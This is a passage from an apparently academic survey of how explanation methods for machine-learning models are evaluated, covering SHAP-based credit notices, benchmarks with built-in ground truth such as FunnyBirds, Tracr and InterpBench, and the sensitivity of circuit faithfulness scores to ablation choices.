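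Their approach is most useful in a concrete case, such as the Wells Fargo procedure for loan rejection notices, which names the factors with the largest SHAP scores relative to an approved reference applicant. The official interpretation of the law requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The setting also helps to choose the reference applicant. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it, and one of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those who scored at or just above the passing mark. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The procedure's published illustration, however, uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

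The setting is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

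Ranking factors by their individual effects, as occlusion does, would name credit history and credit use, but correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4. Comprehensiveness would favour one of those two together with late payments, which would lower the log-odds by 7. All three notices are accurate about something, and the model's formula, though fully known here, doesn't determine which one the applicant should get. Individual effects can't serve as a general rule either, because two factors that are each enough to trigger a penalty would both look irrelevant, like "great" and "love" in the film review. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, and say that a lender who uses the SHAP ranking should justify it.

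This seems right about the lender's choice, but it doesn't follow that a metric is never simply wrong. Hsia and colleagues' random words scored 0.65 because the wrapper reacted to the test. Blurring improved ROAR scores without adding any information about the model, and the frequency table scored well on EVAL-X using only the model's answer. Those scores can't be justified for any use of an explanation that depends on knowing the model's reasons. Each metric arguably measured something correctly, such as the effect of deletion on the wrapped model, but a researcher who reports the result as faithfulness is mistaken. Hsia and colleagues conclude that a metric is unfit to be a benchmark if people can raise the score without improving the explanations.

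Both kinds of problem can arise in the same credit notice. The SHAP calculation relies on the model's output for mixtures of the applicant's values and the reference applicant's. A lender could in principle train a detector for such mixtures, as Hsia and colleagues did for damaged text, and use it to make a harmless factor look decisive without changing any real applicant's decision. Congress required the notices partly to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. The notice would be false even if the reference and the treatment of interactions suited that purpose, and a faithfulness score computed from the same mixtures wouldn't reveal it.

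## Tests on data and models with a built-in right answer

Chan and colleagues had to guess which of two explanations was more faithful because nobody knew the reasons for the model's outputs. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data or the model themselves, so that they know the reasons before they run any explanation method. They then compare each explanation with those reasons, which the method is not given.

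Building in a right answer reintroduces the assumptions, because researchers have to decide what that answer is, make sure that the model uses it, and argue that results on an artificial model apply to ordinary ones.

### Answers planted in the data

The easiest approach is to plant the evidence for each label in the data and train an ordinary network. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, pasted circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, onto busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They trained four image classifiers to name the shape. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help identify the class, and the classifiers reached about 99% accuracy. They therefore take the shape's pixels as the right answer.

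The matched backgrounds are a good reason to give a lower score to a map that highlights the background. The classifier's accuracy is a weaker reason to expect a map to highlight the whole shape, because a classifier could tell a triangle from a circle by its corners alone. An accurate map of that classifier would highlight only the corners and receive a lower score.

*AttributionLab* (2023) shows that networks do take such shortcuts. Zhang, Li and colleagues planted relevant objects in the centre and at the edge of each image and trained a network to 100% accuracy, but the network used only the objects at the edge. A test that expected all the planted objects to be highlighted would have penalised a correct explanation for leaving out the centre.

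Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that when an explanation disagrees with the planted answer, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model. One of his examples is an artificial dataset in which each cluster of points has its own list of relevant features. For one cluster, the list leaves out the horizontal feature, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates the cluster by that feature. An explanation that names this feature describes the network correctly but is marked wrong because the feature isn't on the list. Akhavan Rahnama finds the same ambiguity in removal tests, tests that randomise a model's weights, and studies with human judges.

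Benchmarks for graph networks, which process nodes joined by links (such as the atoms in a molecule), have a similar problem. A common planted answer is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that a square or a triangle alone leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. The paper proposes treating the most compact pattern as the right answer. This removes unnecessary nodes, but if the square and the triangle are each enough, compactness doesn't show which one the network uses when it is given a complete house.

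*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises further pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified in these benchmarks. A network may detect only the motif of class B and predict class A whenever that motif is absent, so the motif planted for class A does not affect its predictions. A trivial rule, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, may also find the planted motif without using the network.

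Better-designed tests leave less doubt about what a model uses. In one test, Zhou and Shah randomised the labels, so a network that predicted the labels of new reviews better than chance had to use the planted text, though not necessarily every word of a planted sentence.

### Features that the model needs but the key excludes

Suppose a hospital weighs a patient in a wheelchair and then weighs the empty wheelchair. The first reading is *x*₁ = *s* + *d*, where *s* is the patient's weight and *d* is the wheelchair's, and the second is *x*₂ = *d*. A model can predict the patient's weight perfectly as *x*₁ − *x*₂. This calculation requires *x*₂, even though *x*₂ alone is unrelated to the patient's weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

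*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same formula and treats importance assigned to *x*₂ as a false positive. Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). They propose that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradient saliency fails this requirement because it gives both readings a score of 1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists several other popular methods that also fail.

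These explanations, however, describe the model correctly. If the patient weighs 70 kg and the wheelchair 15 kg, replacing the second reading with zero raises the model's answer from 70 to 85. The requirement is suited to finding where the data contain information about the patient, which a doctor might reasonably want from a heat map. But a benchmark that uses the requirement to measure faithfulness penalises methods for correctly showing what the model does.

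### Answers read off a transparent model

Akhavan Rahnama proposes testing explanation methods on a model simple enough to read, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Because the model is known to use those weights, any error in the explanation comes from the method. He considers this the only kind of test that avoids confusing the method's errors with the model's.

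But the formula still allows more than one answer. In his example, the label depends on 2*x*₀ − *x*₁. Suppose *x*₀ = 1 and *x*₁ = 5, and their averages in the dataset are 0 and 5.

| Right answer | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Methods it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Weight × value | 2 | −5 | Gradient × input; integrated gradients and occlusion with a reference of zero |
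| Weight × (value − average) | 2 | 0 | Occlusion and SHAP with the average as the replacement |

Depending on the answer key, *x*₁ is half as important as *x*₀, more than twice as important, or irrelevant. The same choice determined which method did best on the deletion test for *f* = 3*a* + *b*.

According to Akhavan Rahnama, the OpenXAI benchmark uses the weights of a logistic regression as the right answer. He objects that the weights are the same for every input, so they describe the model as a whole rather than a particular prediction. He prefers each weight multiplied by its feature's value, but that product depends on where the feature's scale puts zero. If a model gives temperature a weight of 0.1 per degree, a reading of 20 °C contributes 2. Converting the data to kelvins and adjusting the model's constant term leaves every prediction unchanged, but the same temperature now contributes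 29.3.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why the methods fall into families. They prove that eight common methods fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around an input. Three of them (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous features) add noise to the input. The other five (integrated gradients, gradient × input, ordinary LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and occlusion) multiply the input by noise, which shrinks features towards zero or switches them off.

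Han and colleagues propose choosing methods that recover the model whenever the model is linear. For 2*x*₀ − *x*₁, such a method returns 2 and −1, whereas Akhavan Rahnama's key for the input above is 2 and −5. For models that aren't linear, Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate a linear explanation is on one set of nearby inputs, its largest error on some other set is at least the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. They conclude that it's futile to look for the best explanation before specifying which inputs it should cover.

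Akhavan Rahnama also acknowledges that a method's success on a transparent model doesn't show that it will succeed on a complex one.

### Measuring the answer by removing a part

Researchers who control the images can measure the right answer for an ordinary image classifier, even though nobody can read it from the weights. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated pictures of 50 artificial bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings out of 2,592 possible ones. They can render the same bird without its beak, and they included birds with missing parts in the training set so that these pictures stay in distribution. The beak's correct importance is how much the network's score for the bird's species drops when the beak is removed.

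This key describes what the network does, whatever it learned. But the measurement is a form of occlusion, applied to whole parts with an unusually good rule for removing them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually, which the real network may not do. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a species, the key marks both as unimportant, as occlusion did with "great" and "love".

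Another check accepts any set of parts sufficient to identify the species. An explanation can therefore get a perfect score for naming the beak and wings even if the network relied on the tail and feet.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any network, but the order of the methods changed from one network to another. The highest overall score went to BagNet, which judges small patches of an image separately and combines the results linearly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heat map suits BagNet because the network processes pixels more independently. BagNet also comes closest to satisfying the test's assumption, so its lead may partly result from how the test defines the right answer.

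All the methods were weak at estimating the relative importance of the parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be inaccurate or that a heat map may be too simple to describe the network.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extended the approach to three other kinds of data: black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, time series made from the outlines of those silhouettes, and generated tables with three numerical features. The scores below show how much an explanation overlaps with the measured importances, with 1 as a perfect match.

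| Data | Change that defines the right answer | Best method | Selected others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouettes | Remove a body part | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.380 | Gradient 0.378, RISE 0.343, LIME 0.293 |
| Time series | Remove a body part and redraw the outline | RISE, 0.522 | LIME 0.442, KernelSHAP 0.007 |
| Tables | Lower a feature by one step out of 100 | Gradient, 0.980 | LORE 0.784, integrated gradients 0.642, LIME 0.560 |

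The near-perfect score for gradient saliency follows almost directly from how the right answer is defined. In the tables, every feature takes one of the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the right answer is the change in output when the feature falls by 0.01. Dividing that change by 0.01 gives approximately the slope, which is what gradient saliency calculates. Integrated gradients, with a reference of zero, instead measures the feature's contribution over the whole distance from zero. If the right answer had come from setting each feature to zero, integrated gradients would probably have had the advantage.

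Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had good reasons for the small step, which needs no outside replacement value and always produces a valid input. They conclude that different families of methods suit different kinds of data, but their results can't establish this because the definition of the right answer changed along with the data.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure of agreement. On the silhouettes, LIME came last on overlap but first on both other measures. The top overlap scores also varied so much between images (standard deviations of about 0.43) that the order of the leading methods means little.

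### Networks with hand-set weights

After finding that a trained network had ignored planted objects, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it would decide which of several colours covers the most pixels. The first layers detect each colour, later layers count the pixels, and the final layers pass on the totals. A few units combine to detect a single channel value, such as 127 in green, by outputting 1 at that value and 0 at every other whole number. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise a colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. By design, every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

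Zhang and colleagues require a score of at least 0.5 on a measure that combines how much of the highlighting is correct with how much of the right answer it covers. They present the test as one-sided. A method that fails can't be reliable on every network of this type, but a method that passes may still fail elsewhere. The main results were:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when their reference was the true background, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black.
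- LIME scores regions of an image, and whether it passed depended on the program that divided the image into regions.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got wrong whether they counted for or against the answer.
- Grad-CAM and information bottleneck attribution found the pixels that counted in favour of the answer, judged against a blurred key that allowed for their coarse maps.

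The first result partly follows from the design, which defines a pixel as relevant if replacing it with the background changes the output. Using a black reference therefore measures something different. The result is still a useful warning, because nobody knows the correct reference for real photographs, and in this test changing the reference from dark grey to black was enough to turn a pass into a failure.

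Zhang and colleagues also tested the removal scores. One version of the network ignores unfamiliar colours. Another has extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the counts at random, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on out-of-distribution inputs. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the attribution methods correlated with the true ranking.

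| Metric | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds erratically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares summed attributions with the effect of removing groups of features) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When responses were erratic, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can ruin a removal score; experiments on ordinary networks had given only indirect evidence. The size of the effect depends on how Zhang and colleagues wired the extra channels, so the figures don't carry over to trained networks. But insertion reached only 0.42 even without those channels.

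They acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. The colour detectors, for example, switch off completely when one channel changes by a single unit out of 255. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so a gradient method could fail this test for a reason that rarely arises in practice.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers who study circuits need to know the mechanism inside a model as well as the inputs it uses. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

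One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", it first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns this into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce.
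3. It translates each operation into a component. An operation on single positions, such as marking, becomes an MLP (a small network applied at every position). An operation that combines positions, such as averaging, becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the shared memory that components read from and write to.
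6. It writes out the weights.

The residual stream of the compiled model has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for the marks and the averages. Transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, so the model also contains two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end. A circuit-discovery method should therefore identify the first MLP and the second attention layer, and leave out the other two.

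This key follows from the model's construction alone, without any ablation, so it is about as independent of the discovery methods as a key can be. But Tracr models are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never share dimensions the way features in ordinary networks are thought to (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, *INTERPBENCH*, 2024). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the models contain only the components their programs need. A method could score well just by discarding everything that outputs zero.

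Lindner and colleagues made their models more realistic by learning a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Gupta and colleagues reply that this doesn't change the model's structure, so idle components stay at zero.

### Training a network around a known circuit

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, uses Tracr models as templates for training new networks. Of its 86 models, 85 implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2.

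Each new network can have up to four attention heads per layer, more than the program needs. Gupta and colleagues match every component of the Tracr model to a component in the same layer of the new network, and the remaining components are spare. They then train the network by repeating three steps:

1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source, and pick a component of the Tracr model at random. Run the Tracr model on the base, but give that component the value it has on the source. Do the same with the matching component of the new network, and adjust the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer together.
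2. Pick a spare component at random. Run the new network on the base while that component has its value from the source, and adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for the base.
3. Run the new network on the base without any intervention, and adjust the weights towards the correct output.

Suppose the base is "xacx" and the source is "aaxa", whose marks are 0, 0, 1, 0. Giving the Tracr model the source's marks changes its output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The new network's output must change in the same way when its matching MLP takes its value from "aaxa". If a spare attention head takes its value from "aaxa", the output must remain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

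The first and third steps come from an earlier procedure, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the second step because networks trained without it often used their spare components to compute the answer, even though the matched components behaved as the program predicted. They trained each of the 16 models in the main evaluation until it passed every check of both kinds on validation data.

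An analysis of GPT-2 shows why a circuit found by hand is a poor substitute for a known one. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and some attention heads outside the published circuit affected the output more than some heads inside it.

### Whether the benchmark favours methods that intervene

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods on their ability to find the true connections in the 16 models:

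- ACDC works backward from the output and cuts connections whose intervention has little effect on the output.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components off. A second version masks individual connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of intervening on each connection.
- EAP-IG improves these estimates by averaging gradients over several points, as integrated gradients does.

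ACDC did significantly better than both versions of subnetwork probing and much better than plain EAP, but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the benchmark could distinguish methods that the earlier comparison couldn't. On one of the models, however, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

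ACDC searches by intervening on a model's internals, and InterpBench trains its networks to respond correctly to such interventions. ACDC's result on InterpBench may therefore reflect this shared use of interventions. The near-tie with EAP-IG doesn't rule this out, because EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effects of similar interventions.

The training may also have worsened the results of the methods compared with ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every check. They suggest that the small gradients could explain the poor results of plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients. If so, part of ACDC's lead is specific to these models.

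Gupta and colleagues checked the circuits with interventions that they hadn't used in training. When they replaced a component's value with its average, components outside the circuit had almost no effect. In the worst case, the output changed on 9% of inputs, the same as with interchange interventions. When they replaced the value with zero instead (zero ablation), the median component outside the circuit in one model changed the output on 75% of inputs, and at least one changed it on all of them. In another model, zeroing the circuit's components had no effect, but zeroing one component outside it changed 10% of the outputs. They write that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

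The check with averages is not fully independent of the training. Gupta and colleagues explain that the second training step makes spare components constant across the task's inputs, although they may still add a fixed amount to the output. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, so spare components should pass this check whenever the training has worked. Replacing it with zero removes any fixed amount, which can change the output.

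Whether such a component belongs to the circuit depends on how a circuit is defined. If the circuit is whatever makes the output vary with the input, the answer key is correct and zero ablation is misleading. If it is everything the model needs to produce its output, the answer key is incomplete. Interchange interventions rely on the first definition, so a test based on them would penalize a discovery method that uses the second for including components the model needs.

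Gupta and colleagues also ablated all the components outside the circuit at once. Accuracy fell sharply in some models, especially those that output a number instead of a category. They attribute the drop to strict limits on how far a numerical answer may move and to the unnatural state that many simultaneous ablations create. Another possible reason is that training had changed the components outside the circuit only one at a time.

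The benchmark is still useful despite these doubts, because researchers chose each circuit before any discovery method ran, and a method can fail by missing connections or adding false ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors by EAP, EAP-IG and its own method, CircuitLasso, on these 16 models. A score computed without an answer key couldn't have separated the two kinds of error. CircuitLasso made exactly as many errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the models, but the benchmark can't show whether they would also agree on a network trained without interventions.

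### How closely the trained models resemble ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their InterpBench models are realistic. First, the models' weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's weights are. Second, the researchers ran ACDC at various thresholds on InterpBench, Tracr and ordinarily trained models, ablated the components it rejected, and measured accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the accuracies of the InterpBench models correlated more closely with those of the ordinary networks than Tracr's did.

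The second comparison uses ACDC to show that the models are a fair test of ACDC, so it establishes realism only as ACDC measures it. Networks trained without the step for spare components scored slightly higher on realism, although they don't reliably implement the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a strong claim, but the result does show that a model can score well on realism even when the circuit given as its right answer is wrong.

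The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that compares methods on a range of models and tasks, calls the InterpBench tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Gupta and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that InterpBench works as a worst-case analysis, since a method that can't find circuits in these models won't give faithful results on large language models. The argument would be sound if the small models were easier in every respect, but their gradients are unusually small, so a gradient method could fail on them and still work on a network with normal gradients.

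Researchers also can't build such a model for every program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 candidate programs to extend the benchmark. One didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. This check keeps faulty answer keys out of the benchmark, but it also restricts the benchmark to algorithms that a small network can learn in a prescribed form. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on these answer keys by adding descriptions of 163 components in 84 of the circuits, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. Any error in the original circuits would carry over into the agents' scores.

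## Circuits judged by the interventions used to find them

Researchers who look for a circuit in an ordinary language model have no known correct circuit to compare their result with. They score their circuit by intervening on the model, which is usually also how they found it.

### The search and the score

GPT-2's published circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is one of the most studied in any language model. Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A method such as ACDC finds and scores a circuit like this:

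1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version in which no name repeats, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the signals that its components send to one another.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the signal on one connection with its value from the corrupted prompt. Researchers call this resampling.
4. If the output barely changes, cut the connection, which means that it carries the corrupted signal from now on. Otherwise, keep it.
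5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every connection. The connections that remain are the circuit.
6. Score the circuit by running original prompts while every connection outside it carries corrupted signals, and compare the output with the intact model's.

Steps 3 and 6 use the same operation, which can be seen in the formulas. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Let *D*(*C*) be the divergence between the intact model's output and its output when only the connections in *C* carry their original signals.

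search: cut connection *e* if *D*(*C* without *e*) − *D*(*C*) < τ

score: the average of *D*(*C*) over test prompts

As printed, the search rule compares the whole divergence *D* with the threshold τ. But the circuits used to choose the thresholds have divergences of 0.24 to 0.50 with thresholds below 0.002, so τ must apply to the increase in *D* from each cut. *D* is zero before the search begins, so on the prompts used for the search, the final score is the sum of the increases that the search accepted.

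Fresh test prompts guard against double dipping, but the test still replaces signals the same way the search did. If the corrupted signals put the remaining components into a state that never occurs in normal use, the search keeps connections that work in that state, and those connections then score well on the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that each of their circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but circuits selected for low divergence should beat random sets whether or not the search has found the mechanism.

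The overlap isn't always this complete. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The researchers who found the IOI circuit by hand searched by replacing signals along individual paths, but scored the circuit by replacing the whole output of components with averages. This difference makes their score a little more independent of their search, but it also makes the score depend on a choice they could have made differently.

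### What the 87% depends on

The IOI circuit's published score of 87% is based on the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities.

recovery = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

A recovery above 100% means the circuit scores the right name further above the wrong one than the full model does. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

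| Change to the test | Effect on recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Replace signals on connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower; statistically significant for components but not for connections |
| Stop distinguishing between word positions | Lower |
| Take the averages over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

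The original hypothesis specified connections at particular word positions, so the test that best matches it replaces signals on connections and distinguishes positions. The median recovery in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such scores would have given the original researchers much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

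The order of averaging can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

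Resampling can also add information. In another task, a model names the sport a famous athlete plays, choosing between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the signals with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With resampled signals it was right 0% of the time, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement signals carried a wrong answer. Similarly, a grey square gives an image classifier a pattern to respond to.

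Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. As in the InterpBench models, replacing activations with zeros also removes whatever is the same across all the prompts, including the information that the next word should be a name. Zeros therefore suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, while averages suit one who only wants to know how the model picks between two names. Shanklin and colleagues defend removal scores on similar grounds, arguing that different metrics test different claims.

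The same choice affects the answer keys of compiled models. In the Tracr program that calculates the fraction of letters that are "x", the attention layer needs each letter's position, which it gets directly from the input. Positions don't vary between strings, so resampling this connection changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. The two interventions therefore give the same list of components in the circuit but different lists of connections. An earlier evaluation of three discovery algorithms, all based on resampling, had used the answer key based on setting connections to zero, and the algorithms didn't fully recover it. When Miller and colleagues used the key based on resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. This shows that the algorithms find what they are designed to find, but not whether the position connection, which the program needs, belongs in an explanation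 of how the program works.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use these scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often this leads to choosing the wrong one. They compared only circuits of exactly the same size, because a larger circuit tends to preserve more behaviour simply by keeping more of the model.

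They gave each circuit *S* two scores. The faithfulness score *F*(*S*) is the negative KL divergence from the intact model's output, averaged over 100 validation prompts. The behaviour score *Q*(*S*) is the share of answers on 100 different test prompts that match the intact model's, including its mistakes. (For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, any valid later year counts.) For two circuits *B* and *W*, the faithfulness score misranks the pair if

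*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*)

Geng and colleagues used four tasks with published circuits, three of them in GPT-2, and ten of the InterpBench models, which Gupta and colleagues had trained to implement known circuits. To test the score separately from any search, they first made candidates by randomly swapping connections (attention heads in one task) in and out of the known or published circuits. With resampled signals, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these candidates on the four tasks with published circuits and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. It misranked some pairs even when the circuits differed from the original by a single swap.

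They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method produced. These are the results for the four tasks with published circuits. The faithfulness score used one of three kinds of replacement signal, while *Q* stayed the same.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked, resampled signals | Averages | Zeros | Average loss in *Q* when misranked, resampled signals |
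| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

A coin toss would misrank about half the pairs, so the score is informative with resampled signals and close to useless with zeros. The average losses in the last column are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with corrupted signals from three other prompts, for 300 runs per circuit. In a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three answers in 300, so chance differences between the two sets of prompts probably explain some of the reversals. The two scores also measure different things, since *F* compares whole probability distributions while *Q* depends only on the top answer, which a tiny change can flip.

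Among the circuits made by random swaps on the four tasks with published circuits, 333 of the 2,879 reversals with resampled signals favored a circuit that was worse by at least five points, so not all the reversals are near-ties. Changing the formula for *F* didn't help much. Across all three kinds of replacement signal, the KL divergence and two measures based on logits and probabilities all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits. All three formulas use the output of the same intervention, so their agreement on a circuit is little better as evidence than one of them alone.

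Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, an effect they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs now come from another prompt, so one circuit may score higher than another because those inputs disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points that were misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on random subsets of the cut connections, ten at each of five sizes, and checked whether the ranking reversed. They then confirmed the successful subsets on the test prompts. This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, a subset of the smallest size was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

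This is good evidence that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuits, since nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence that the distortion made the original ranking wrong. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some subset might reverse almost any close ranking, in either direction. The reversal could easily hold on new prompts as well. To interpret the 96, we would need to know how many correct rankings the same search can overturn. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit would never have computed.

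### The yardstick also replaces signals

*Q* has the same weakness as the score it is meant to check. A circuit can't run on its own, because its components need inputs from the connections that the researchers cut. Any measure of how well it reproduces the model's behaviour therefore depends on what replaces those inputs. Geng and colleagues calculated *Q* with resampled signals, which come from other prompts, so the circuit they call better is the one that reproduces more of the model's answers with those signals. It could do so because it tolerates them, just as a circuit with a high *F* could.

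Every method has its lowest error rate in the table's column for resampled signals, but *Q* uses resampled signals too, so *F* and *Q* share the most in that column. The comparison therefore can't show that resampling is more faithful than averages or zeros. If Geng and colleagues had calculated *Q* with zeros, the column for zeros might have had the lowest rates.

They support *Q* with evidence that the known InterpBench circuits score between 97.33% and 100%, that the published IOI circuit scores 99%, and that scores generally fall as they replace more of a circuit. So *Q* detects serious damage, but it is less good at identifying the true mechanism among strong candidates. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by EAP-IG had an average *Q* at least as high as the known circuit's, and on one task they averaged 100% against the known circuit's 97.78%. In the Docstring task, where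 a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the published circuit scored only 34%, and three of the four methods found circuits that scored higher on average.

The InterpBench result doesn't prove that EAP-IG's circuits are wrong. To make the known circuits run correctly as sets of connections, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each true component, which expanded one circuit from 30 connections to 587. A discovered circuit of the same size could contain the whole mechanism and differ only in the extra connections, and *Q* can't distinguish that case from a circuit that produces the same answers through a different mechanism. Geng and colleagues say that they establish a failure relative to behaviour, not to the identity of the mechanism. They prove that two scores based on interventions often disagree, sometimes by a lot, so at least one of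 them must be a poor guide to the mechanism.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Miller and colleagues worry that a different ablation could have led researchers to a different circuit "and, therefore, a different underlying algorithm". Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence against inferring a different algorithm from a different circuit. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia language models, which produced 75 circuits.

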